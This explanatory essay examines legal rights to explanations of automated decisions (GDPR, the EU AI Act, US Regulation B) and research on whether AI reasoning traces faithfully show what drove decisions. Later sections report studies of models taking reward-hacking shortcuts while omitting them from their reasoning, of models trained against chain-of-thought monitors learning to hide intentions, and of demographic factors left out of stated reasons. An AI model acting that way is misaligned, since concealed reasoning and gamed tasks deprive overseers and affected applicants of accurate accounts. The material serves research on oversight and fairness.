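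A judge or regulator who sees the protected material can at least catch a false explanation, so this procedure is probably the judgment's best protection against one. But it is slow, because the Court interprets EU law and leaves the dispute itself to the national court, as it explained in its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). CK's case, which concerned a phone contract worth €120 a year, went back to Vienna more than five years after she had won her original ruling.

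### What developers must give a bank

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, distinguishes the "provider", which develops an AI system or puts its name on it, from the "deployer", which uses it. If a bank buys credit-scoring software, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The strictest duties cover "high-risk" systems, which include those that evaluate people's creditworthiness (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026). Leaseurope is a trade association for leasing companies, which run such checks themselves.

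The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 13* requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also give deployers instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, how it can help explain its output. The article doesn't require providers to give any of this information to the loan applicant.

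The instructions must also describe the system's performance for particular groups "when appropriate". This is the closest that Articles 13, 14 and 86 come to requiring group outcome data, but it may not help much with the loan example. AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), an online copy of the law, defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. A credit score's purpose is to predict repayment. A provider could truthfully report that its system predicts repayment equally well for both groups while the bank approves one of them far less often.

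Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

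These articles require more than disclosure. Letting a loan officer read the score without the authority to reject it would not satisfy them. However, the law requires that officers be able to remain aware of automation bias, and an officer who knows about it can still accept a wrong score. Article 14 also doesn't set a minimum time for each file, so an officer with two minutes per application may have all the required powers and rarely use them.

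### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives affected persons a right to an explanation. In a legal opinion for Austria's social affairs ministry, *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (2025), Wendehorst and Dorffner describe it as the only right in the strict sense that the Act gives to affected persons. The Commission had drafted the Act mainly as a product safety law without such a right, and the European Parliament added it fairly late.

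Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person the right to ask the deployer of an AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The system must be on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which covers areas such as hiring, education, credit and public benefits. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so a person would normally use the GDPR for a fully automated refusal.

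Article 86 is more useful when a person makes the final decision. Wendehorst and Dorffner conclude that it covers any use of a system that by its nature can substantially influence the outcome, even if a human reviews each case. AlgoSoc's piece adds that the right can apply to systems that process no personal data, and that people can use it without going to court.

It also has gaps. A provider can decide that its system isn't high-risk because it only does something minor, such as a narrow procedural task. *AI Act*, a law firm's overview (Kowalski, 2026), notes that providers make this assessment themselves. Wendehorst and Dorffner think a deployer shouldn't be able to claim the same exemption by arguing that it used a high-risk system for something minor.

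The simplest systems may fall outside the Act. To count as an AI system, software must infer from its input how to generate an output. If bank staff wrote the two lending tests by hand and a computer only applies them, the bank may not be using AI under the Act. The GDPR would still cover an automatic refusal, because its rules don't depend on whether the software counts as AI.

### Which dates moved in 2026

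The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Days earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Article 86, explanation for affected persons | August 2, 2026 |
| Articles 13, 14 and 26, for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring | December 2, 2027 |
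| Articles 13, 14 and 26, for systems that fall under EU product safety laws | August 2, 2028 |

The amendment postponed three sections of the Act's Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so its starting date did not change. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86*, part of a widely used online guide to the Act, also gives that date as August 2, 2026.

People may still find the Article 86 right to an explanation hard to use before the end of 2027, because the article that defines which systems are high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. A bank could argue that until that article applies, no system is legally high-risk and nobody can claim an explanation. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list of high-risk uses, and that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to. Both arguments seem plausible, and a court may have to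 choose between them.

The duty to tell people that a high-risk system helped decide their case has also been postponed until December 2027. Before the postponement, Wendehorst and Dorffner warned that people can't ask about a system they don't know about. They suggest that a company should have to give some account of its decision if there are objective signs that it used such a system, such as most firms in its industry using one.

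If a high-risk system was on the market before the new date, the Act applies to companies using it only when its design later changes significantly. Read literally, this could exempt a bank from Article 86 for as long as it keeps its present scoring software. An applicant could still rely on the GDPR, although according to Kowalski, the European Parliament was also considering separate amendments to that law in August 2026.

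### Refusal notices in the United States

American lenders have had to explain credit refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must send an "adverse action notice", usually within 30 days of a completed application. The notice must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The lender can't simply say that she fell short of the required score or didn't meet its internal standards.

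The reasons a lender gives must be the ones it actually used. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, told lenders that they couldn't avoid this duty by using an algorithm too complex for them to understand. In 2023 it added that they couldn't pick the closest reason on the official sample form if that reason didn't reflect the real one. The Court of Justice later took much the same view of complexity as an excuse.

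American notices can be very short, however. The official commentary on Regulation B advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. It also allows a lender to name a factor without explaining how it counted against her. For example, the lender may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence", so the applicant in the loan refusal wouldn't learn that the bank wanted five years.

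Even in choosing the principal reasons, a lender has some discretion and could defend more than one ranking as accurate. For credit scores, the commentary accepts several methods, two of which compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average, either for applicants who just passed or for all applicants. Suppose the applicant receives 10 points for length of residence and 30 for income. If applicants who just passed average 25 and 35, she is 15 points behind on residence and 5 behind on income, so residence is the top reason. If all applicants average 20 and 50, she is 10 points behind on residence and 20 behind on income, so income is the top reason.

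The notice also serves a different purpose from a European explanation. Regulation B doesn't require the lender to reconsider the refusal or have a human review it. If the lender used a credit report, another law entitles the applicant to a free copy and lets her dispute any errors she finds. If she suspects discrimination, she can complain to a federal agency or sue.

Suing over unequal effects may become much harder. In November 2025 the Bureau proposed amending Regulation B because, in its view, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't cover disparate impact. The proposal left the duty to give reasons in place, so a lender would still have to tell applicants that length of residence counted against them. But applicants couldn't use the act to challenge the residence rule just because it excludes one group far more often. Mortgages also come under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme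 Court interpreted in 2015 as covering unequal effects.

### NIST's four principles

The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separated several of these ideas in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The principles are voluntary and apply to the system itself.

1. **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
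2. **Meaningful:** the intended audience can understand the explanation.
3. **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output or how it works.
4. **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident in its output.

A system can meet the principle of explanation with reasons that are unintelligible or wrong, so NIST lists meaningfulness and explanation accuracy as separate principles. In CK's case, Dun & Bradstreet gave her an explanation, but "equal weighting" meant little to her, and the score the company supplied didn't match the one that led to the refusal. NIST also distinguishes an accurate explanation from an accurate decision.

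The principle of knowledge limits goes beyond most explanation laws. Under it, if a lender trained its system only on people with long credit histories, the system should flag an applicant who has just arrived from abroad instead of scoring her as usual. A loan officer would then know when to be careful, even if nobody could explain the score.

None of NIST's four principles of explainable AI requires a comparison between groups. NIST treats fairness and the reduction of harmful bias as properties of trustworthy AI separate from explainability, which is reasonable as long as people don't assume that an explainable system is fair.

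### The loan refusal under each law

Suppose the bank complies fully with each law. The applicant whose only problem is the five-year address rule might receive the following invented explanations.

| Law | Explanation | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | "We used your income and your time at your address. With five years there, you would have received the loan." | Ask for a human to review the refusal, give her side and contest it |
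| AI Act, Article 86 | "An AI system scored your application, and an officer relied on the score. Your short time at your address counted most." | Decide whether she has a claim under another law |
| US Regulation B | "Length of residence." | Look for errors, complain to an agency or sue |

The European versions would help her a great deal if the bank had made a mistake, such as recording a change of apartment number as a move. She could send in her lease, and a reviewer could correct the record and approve the loan. The American notice would at least point her to the right part of her file.

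If the bank has her address history right, the reviewer will confirm that the bank applied the rule correctly. She wouldn't learn about the gap in approval rates between the groups from any of the three explanations. The Court of Justice defined the GDPR explanation in terms of how a company used the person's own data, and the other group's approval rate isn't part of her data. She could still argue that the rule discriminates, but without figures to support her.

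### Leaving discrimination to equality law

Defenders of explanation rights can reply that critics expect too much of these rights. The Court of Justice said the main purpose of the GDPR explanation is to help people contest decisions about themselves. Other laws determine whether the bank may use its rule at all. In their main example, a credit check, Wendehorst and Dorffner look for the answer in consumer credit law, equality law and data protection law. They see Article 86 as helping people enforce their rights under those laws. They write that new EU consumer credit rules make discriminatory lending decisions unlawful, and that the ban presumably covers indirect discrimination.

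This division of labor makes sense because a single applicant can't do much with thousands of decisions, and the bank couldn't send her other customers' files without violating their privacy. A regulator can demand the files and hire a statistician. The 2026 amendment also clarified how bodies that enforce the right to non-discrimination can obtain documents that companies keep under the AI Act. These bodies send their requests to the national authority that supervises AI products, which must respond without undue delay and request the documents from the company if necessary.

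The reply depends on equality law, though, and that law has gaps. Wendehorst and Dorffner doubt that Austrian law protects people from discrimination in mortgage lending, because its general equality act covers services available to the public and banks negotiate mortgages individually. Many of the documents that equality bodies could request won't have to exist until the high-risk duties begin in December 2027. The amendment also allows a bank to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect bias, but the full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) specifies that this permission does not oblige the bank to look for bias. Some laws elsewhere require bias audits.

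Someone also has to bring the case, and claimants often lack the facts they need. In EU equality law, the burden of proof moves to the defendant only once the claimant has established facts that suggest discrimination. The Court of Justice dealt with this problem in *Meister* (2012), after a German company twice rejected a woman for a software job without an interview or any reasons. The court held that she had no right to learn whether the company had hired someone else, or on what criteria, but that a national court could count the company's refusal to give her any information as one of the facts suggesting discrimination. A company that gives no information therefore takes a legal risk, which a bank can avoid by sending every applicant a clear and truthful letter, even if its rule excludes one group twice as often as another.

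The letters can still help an equality body start an investigation. If thirty people from one neighborhood complain and all their letters mention length of residence, the body knows which rule to investigate and what data to request. This works only if length of residence was the real reason. If the bank's software had produced a more respectable reason, such as income, the investigators would first test the wrong rule.

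## Whether disclosed reasons are the ones that moved the decision

If a bank decides by a short written formula, the reasons in its refusal letter are sure to be the ones that produced the decision. For complex models, a second program usually estimates the reasons, and its estimates may be wrong. A language model writes its own reasons, and nothing ensures that they match what produced the decision.

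Researchers can use paired tests to check whether an AI system's stated reasons are the ones that moved its decisions, without relying on a reader's judgment of the explanations. They change one detail of the input, then see whether the decision changes and whether the stated reasons mention that detail. A detail that systematically shifts the decisions but rarely appears in the reasons is an unstated factor.

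### Early tests of traces and attributions

Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave two chatbots multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples, and reordered the answer options in the examples so that the correct answer was always (A). The chatbots began choosing (A) more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. In another test, the chatbots gave answers that matched social stereotypes and justified them with details from the question.

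Older explanation methods, in which a simple model imitates a complex one, can be less accurate for some groups of people than for others. In 2022 Aparna Balagopalan and colleagues, most of them at MIT, measured how well the simple model's predictions matched the complex model's within each group. According to MIT News' *In bias we trust?*, they used four datasets on high-stakes outcomes, such as whether a patient dies in intensive care or a law school applicant will pass the bar exam. The match was often worse for disadvantaged groups, by as much as 21%, and special training methods narrowed the gaps without closing them. A lender that knows only the average accuracy of its explanations could therefore miss that one group receives wrong reasons more often.

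Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). For neural networks and other moderately flexible models, some attribution methods can be no better than random guessing at showing what would happen if an input changed slightly. The proof covers methods with two properties that developers usually want: the scores for one output add up to the difference between that output and a baseline, such as the average output, and the scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of each model's scores. SHAP, one of the most popular methods, has both.

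Suppose two lenders score applicants on income alone. Both give an applicant who earns £30,000 a score of 615, and both average 600 across all applicants, so income gets an attribution of +15 at each. At the first lender the score rises steadily with income, while at the second it stays flat between £25,000 and £40,000. The applicant can't tell from "+15" which lender would give her a higher score if she earned £2,000 more. She could find out by submitting the form again with the higher income. Bilodeau and colleagues note that running a model repeatedly can answer a specific question better than an attribution.

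### Résumés that differ only in who the candidate appears to be

Hiring suits this kind of test because researchers can change the name on a résumé and leave the qualifications alone. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models to screen the résumés of information technology workers, with names that suggested a Black or white, male or female candidate. Every prompt included one of four versions of an instruction not to discriminate. The instruction worked when the prompt was simple, and the models recommended interviews for each group at nearly equal rates.

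Gaps in interview rates appeared when Karvonen and Marks made the task more realistic by adding a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. One model, Mistral Small 24B, went from favoring Black candidates by 2 percentage points to favoring them by 11. Across models and settings, the gaps reached 12 points and consistently favored Black candidates over white candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that phrases about diversity in Meta's description were responsible, but the gaps stayed about the same size when they deleted those phrases.

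With Meta's description in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favored Black candidates by 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gap disappeared when the models had to reason step by step before answering, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that last test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone. An employer that tested its step-by-step prompt only before adding the 10% instruction would have missed this gap.

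Karvonen and Marks then searched the models' written reasoning for words connected with race and gender, and also had GPT-4o review it, but found no mention of either. They also tested Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning mode in a setting where the model chose Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. Changing the candidate's apparent race or gender flipped the decision on 63 résumés, and none of the reasoning traces for those résumés acknowledged it.

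The trace's failure to mention race or gender doesn't prove that either caused each flip, since a model's decision on a close case can change for no particular reason. Karvonen and Marks provide better evidence from an experiment on the internals of four open models. They recorded each model's average internal activity on texts that signaled Black people and on texts that signaled white people, and took the difference as the model's "direction" for race. They found a direction for gender the same way. While the model read a résumé, they reset its activity along both directions to a neutral midpoint. The gaps typically fell below 1 point and never exceeded 2.5, while scores on a general knowledge test dropped by 0.1 to 3.7 points. If the models had been reacting to something unrelated to race and gender, the reset should have made little difference to the gaps.

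Karvonen and Marks also tested résumés without names. They added membership in an alumni network, either at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, or at Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. The models favored the Howard and Morehouse candidates, and the same edit reduced this gap. A college also signals prestige and region, as Karvonen and Marks acknowledge, but the effect of the edit suggests that the models were partly inferring race.

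These résumés usually came without a detailed job description, so the gaps might be larger or smaller in a real hiring process.

### Searching for factors nobody suspected

Karvonen and Marks knew which traits they were looking for, but Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, developed an automated search that doesn't need a list of traits in advance. They tried it on seven models, each acting as a recruiter, a loan officer and a university admissions officer. They created 2,500 synthetic applications for the loan task. The search has four main steps.

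1. A language model reads 30 sample applications and lists features that might influence a decision, such as the applicant's gender or the tone of the writing. It doesn't see any of the tested model's answers.
2. Another model rewrites each application in two versions that differ in one of these features.
3. The tested model reasons about each version and decides whether to approve it.
4. Wherever the two decisions differ, a further model reads the reasoning and judges whether the tested model cited the feature as a reason.

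A feature counts as an unstated factor if the flipped decisions favor one version more often than chance would explain and the tested model cited the feature in no more than 30% of the flipped pairs.

For the first requirement, Arcuschin and colleagues use McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It ignores pairs in which both versions got the same decision, because they provide no evidence that the feature mattered. Call the number of pairs in which the model approved only the first version b, and the number in which it approved only the second version c. If the feature has no effect, b and c should be roughly equal, like heads and tails. The basic form of the statistic is:

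χ² = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

If 40 pairs flip and they split 22 to 18, the statistic is 16 ÷ 40 = 0.4, which is unremarkable. If they split 30 to 10, it is 400 ÷ 40 = 10, well above 3.84, a value that chance alone exceeds only 5% of the time. But someone who tests 100 features will get about five values above 3.84 by luck. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore divide the 5% by the number of features they test on each model. With 100 features, the statistic would have to reach about 12, so a split of 30 to 10 would no longer be enough.

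The 30% threshold allows for mistakes by the model that reads the reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues found that changing it makes fairly little difference, because the tested models tend to cite a feature either often or hardly ever. The rules for what counts as citing matter more. Repeating an applicant's religion while summarizing the file doesn't count, but mentioning it and dismissing it as irrelevant does.

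### A loan decision and one sentence about religion

One pair of loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other without giving religion as a reason in either case. Both times it discussed the applicant's debts relative to income. In the rejection it treated them as too serious to overcome, and in the approval it treated them as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness.

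Across 2,500 such pairs, the model approved the minority-religion version 3.7 percentage points more often. The probability of a result this lopsided occurring by chance was less than one in a million. The model cited religion in 12.4% of the pairs where its decision changed, well under the 30% threshold.

From those published figures, we can estimate that about 350 decisions flipped, roughly 221 in favor of the minority religion and 129 in favor of the majority one. These counts fit the published probability, which corresponds to a value of about 24 for (221 − 129)² ÷ 350. The 129 flips toward the majority religion suggest that many flips had nothing to do with religion. Arcuschin and colleagues ran the models with some randomness in word choice, so a borderline application could get a different answer on a second reading. One flipped pair is therefore weak evidence that religion affected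 the decision, and a trace that leaves out religion is not unfaithful if religion played no part.

This makes the 12.4% figure, about 43 of the 350 flips, harder to interpret. At one extreme, religion might have caused only the surplus of 92 flips, and all 43 mentions might have been among them. The model would then have named religion in 47% of the flips it caused, rather than 12.4%, but that is still less than half.

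The same model's results for ethnicity are harder to explain away. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applications 6 points more often when they described the applicant as belonging to an ethnic minority. The figures imply that the decision changed in about 150 of the 1,490 pairs, with roughly 120 changes favoring the minority applicant and 30 favoring the other. The model cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of these 150 pairs, or two or three cases. Even if ethnicity caused only the 90 extra changes in the minority applicant's favor, the model cited it in about 3% of them.

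One of these pairs concerned a 55-year-old janitor who reported an income of $156,564 and wanted a loan for a motorcycle. When the application described him as Caucasian, the model rejected him, and its trace included the points that janitors typically earn far less and that the application might be fraudulent. When the application described him as African American, the model approved the loan, and its trace described the same income as strong. A loan officer who read only the rejection would probably find the suspicion sensible, because the income is odd for a janitor. The officer would need to compare the two traces to see the problem.

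### Factors the models did state

Arcuschin and colleagues also found many features that affected the models' decisions and that the models openly discussed, such as how close an applicant lived to the job and whether they had international experience. In the loan task, the checks for stated factors removed 97% of the candidate features for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba.

Across the seven models and three tasks, 52 unstated factors remained, with an average effect of 3.4 percentage points. For 17 of them, the 95% confidence interval includes zero, partly because the method used to calculate the intervals ignores the pairing. Even so, some of the individual estimates are shaky. The broader pattern is more secure. When Arcuschin and colleagues repeated the loan test five times on one model, they found a gender effect every time and never found effects that contradicted each other.

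Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic traits far more often than the other models. One race-related feature appeared in 6% of GPT-4.1's ordinary responses and 67.5% of Grok's. In the admissions task, some of Grok's responses included the argument that an applicant's background would add diversity. Of the 30 features that the search flagged in the other six models, only three were unstated factors for Grok. Ten of the other 27 were excluded because Grok mentioned them, and 17 because they had no significant effect on its decisions, so Grok's good result is only partly due to its openness.

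Grok's disclosures were also uneven in quality. In the loan task it would note an applicant's heritage and call it "irrelevant to financial underwriting". The search counts such a remark as stating the factor, even if the trait did influence the decision. A loan officer who read the remark would at least know which detail to change in a second run, but she might believe it and skip that run.

To measure how much the search misses, Arcuschin and colleagues planted preferences in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. In 40 cases they told the model to favor certain applicants and hide this in its reasoning. The search detected 34 of these, and it correctly excluded all 40 cases in which they had told the model to state its preference. So the search seems more likely to miss an unstated factor than to report one falsely, at least when the preference is strong. It also can't find a feature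 that the first model didn't list.

### Why "bias" is a descriptive term here

Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic shift in decisions caused by an attribute of the input, whether or not the shift is unfair. They need a neutral definition because their search can't distinguish a prejudice from a reasonable criterion that is missing from the model's stated reasons.

Counting how often a decision flips when the writing style changes cannot settle whether style is a legitimate reason for the decision. Gemma 3 27B approved applications in formal language 4.4 points more often than the same applications in casual language. For a request to fund a vacation, its response cited a "significant red flag" in the casual version and a very low overall risk in the formal one. Both Gemma models also favored applications in flawless English over those with mistakes. A lender might argue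 that careful writing indicates a careful borrower. A court might answer that mistakes in English are a proxy for ethnicity, and that the lender has no evidence that they predict default.

The rewritten versions can also differ in more than the intended feature. Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 42% of the candidate features after checking for this problem, and warn that some flawed pairs may have survived. They therefore treat each unstated factor as something to investigate, not as a finding of discrimination.

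All the unstated gender factors the researchers found favored women, and all those involving race or ethnicity favored minorities. Whether a trace is faithful doesn't depend on which group these factors favor. If a model rejects a man because of his sex, he can't learn this from a trace that discusses only his test scores, and the ban on direct discrimination protects him too.

The direction of racial bias has also changed over time. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favored white-sounding names by 2.1 points, slightly more than employers did in a large field experiment. Of the 13 models released later, nine favored Black-sounding names by up to 3 points and four showed no significant gap. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap for either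 race or gender. Gao and colleagues think changes in how developers train models after the initial stage could explain the shift.

This is encouraging but provides little evidence about faithfulness, because Gao and colleagues asked for one-word answers and switched off reasoning where they could. All seven models in *Biases in the Blind Spot* date from 2025. Newer models may or may not have smaller gaps or better traces.

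A model that treats candidates equally in one task may not do so in another. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, had five models estimate salaries from 2,484 résumés, with male and female versions of each. Whether playing a regular recruiter or a senior expert, every model gave the male versions a higher average salary, by about 1% to 2.8%. Part of the gap came from adjectives such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women, which Keita and colleagues added to reflect how people often describe candidates. When the descriptions were the same, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models playing a regular recruiter, but in only one of four playing a senior expert.

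Some of those models, including GPT-3.5, are old, and the study differs from the others in many ways. Still, an employer's software could slightly favor women for interviews and men for pay, and the employer would miss one of these biases if it tested only one kind of output.

### How training can remove reasons from a trace

A developer's training can also make a trace less faithful, as OpenAI feared when it began hiding its traces. Something like this happened at Google. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means taking shortcuts, such as writing a program that passes the tests without doing the job.

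*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, while features of its solutions that Google associates with hacking became 26% more common.

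Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and that their number grew by the same 26%. Someone reading the traces would have found 888 admitted shortcuts at the start and 801 at the end, and might have concluded that the penalty was working, while silent shortcuts would have risen from 112 to 459.

In a comparable Google run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts at about the same rate, so the penalty probably caused the change. The run was small and not part of any model that Google released, and programming shortcuts are very different from loan decisions. But a developer that penalized a lending model for mentioning ethnicity might well get fewer mentions and the same gap in approvals.

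In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can detect misbehavior far more accurately than one that sees only its actions, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. This gives developers, at least, a strong reason to keep reasoning traces. But they also found that training directly against what the monitor sees can quickly teach a model to hide its intentions and continue misbehaving.

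Developers may cause the same problem without penalizing any particular words. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers trained open models on programming tasks with known loopholes. In some runs they added a KL penalty, a common safeguard that discourages a model from drifting too far from its earlier behavior. The models learned to use the loopholes while writing reasoning about solving the tasks properly. One possible explanation is that the original model rarely wrote about cheating, so the KL penalty was small for cheating but larger for admitting it. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK's AI Security Institute have since run follow-up experiments.

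### When a trace is more reliable

Traces are probably most reliable when a model can't do the task without them, as Scott Emmons and colleagues argue in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). They distinguish reasoning that a model uses to compute its answer from reasoning that merely rationalizes it.

If a model can't schedule twelve meetings around six people's calendars in one go, it has to write down which slots remain free and refer back to them later. A reader can follow these steps, and a model that tried to conceal them would risk losing track. The independent evaluator METR (2025) repeated part of the study with two Claude models and GPT-4o. The tested models struggled to evade the monitors, even after a separate model repeatedly improved the instructions for hiding the reasoning.

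Screening a résumé is different because a model can answer yes or no without writing anything first, as all 14 models did in Gao and colleagues' study. Karvonen and Marks suggest that this is why the reasoning traces in their study never mentioned race or gender. A model that doesn't need its reasoning to reach a decision can easily produce a respectable justification for either answer.

Training a model to reason at length may not make its stated reasons more complete. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B with a similar model that had no such training and found the same number of unstated factors in the loan task, though the factors differed. This is only one comparison, on older models, but it is a reason not to assume that a longer trace is more complete.

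A loan decision involves both kinds of task. The model may need to calculate the applicant's monthly repayments and compare them with her income, and a loan officer can check that arithmetic line by line. The model must also weigh high debt against a steady job, and it can do this without recording what decided the outcome. In the pair that differed by a sentence about religion, an officer could have confirmed every financial figure in both traces and still not known why the model approved only one of the loans.

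## Experiments on catching wrong answers

The traces for the two loan applications that differed by a sentence about religion were missing something the officer needed to know. Other mistakes, such as a wrong sum or a claim that contradicts the applicant's file, are visible in a trace, and a careful reader could catch them. To test whether people do, researchers have given participants AI advice that is sometimes wrong, shown some of them an explanation or a reasoning trace, and compared how well each group does.

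Participants can accept a wrong output, which is overreliance, or reject a right one, which is underreliance. An explanation that only makes people more trusting will reduce underreliance and increase overreliance without making them better at checking. An experiment can reveal this only if it includes enough wrong outputs and counts responses to them separately.

### Clear models and missed mistakes

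An early series of experiments tested the kind of readable model that Rudin recommends. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked 3,800 people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and predicted prices, but only some people also saw the formula behind the predictions. The simplest formula used just the floor area and the number of bathrooms.

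People who saw the simple formula were better at guessing what price the model would give a new apartment, so they had understood it. But they didn't follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where it was more accurate than they were. The last two apartments in the first experiment were unusual, with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. People who could see the formula corrected these mistakes less than people who couldn't.

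Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula gave people too much to look at. In a later experiment, participants made their own estimate before they saw the model, and those with the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than before. In another, a note pointed out which apartments were unusual, and the difference between participants with and without the formula nearly disappeared. People evidently knew how to adjust for an extra bathroom once they noticed it. However, the participants were laypeople, and an estate agent might have noticed the unusual features without the note.

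### Accepting right and wrong answers alike

Other studies from this period reported that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in those studies was usually much more accurate than the participants. In one study of fake reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with the AI's help, but they would have done better by always agreeing with the AI, which was right 87.0% of the time.

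An explanation can therefore raise people's scores without helping them check anything. Suppose it leads people to accept one more in every ten of an AI's yes-or-no answers, whether right or wrong. If the AI gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, people accept nine more right answers and one more wrong one, so they make eight more correct decisions. If it gives 50 of each, they accept five more right answers and five more wrong ones, so their score doesn't change. An experiment using the first set of answers would seem to show that explanations help, even though people are equally uncritical in both cases.

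This makes some positive results hard to interpret. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about trust, with and without explanations from a language model. The explanations raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. If most of the explanations supported the right answer, persuasion alone could account for the gain in accuracy.

Bansal and colleagues used an AI about as accurate as the participants to separate persuasion from checking. The 1,626 participants either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and others also saw explanations. On the beer reviews, people alone averaged 82% accuracy and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and adding an explanation did not improve on that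 (88%).

The average combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, explanations of the AI's answers made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, people with explanations did about 5% better when the AI was wrong. Most of its mistakes there were on reviews that people found easy, and participants learned after each review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues think participants may have seen the AI fail on obvious cases and stopped relying on it.

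Researchers have found similar effects with language models, whose explanations are much more polished. Si and colleagues found in 2024 that ChatGPT's explanations made users less accurate when its answer was wrong, according to *The Decision to Verify* (2026). Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that links to sources had a more balanced effect and discouraged people from accepting wrong answers. Simply seeing the AI's answer may account for some of the pattern. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's suggestions improved by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right, but not significantly on those it got wrong.

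### Explanations that let people verify the answer

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who both worked on the study with Bansal, later proposed a reason for the mixed results (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023). They argue that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer, so describing how the AI reached the answer isn't enough.

The main example is a maze. An AI says that there is a way through. Without an explanation, the user must either trust the AI or solve the maze herself. If the AI highlights a path, she can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Many problems in computer science also have answers that are easier to check than to find. Coloring a large map with three colors so that no neighboring regions match can take a huge amount of trial and error, but anyone can check a finished map by looking at each border once.

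The maze also shows that an explanation may support only one kind of answer. A highlighted path can prove that a way through exists. But if the path crosses a wall, the user knows only that this path fails, and there may be another one.

Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from earlier experiments to see whether people with AI help did better than both people alone and the AI alone. They judged that the explanation allowed verification in five cases, such as mazes and trivia questions, and people with AI help did better in all five. They did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three they did just as well when they saw the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves when the results were already public.

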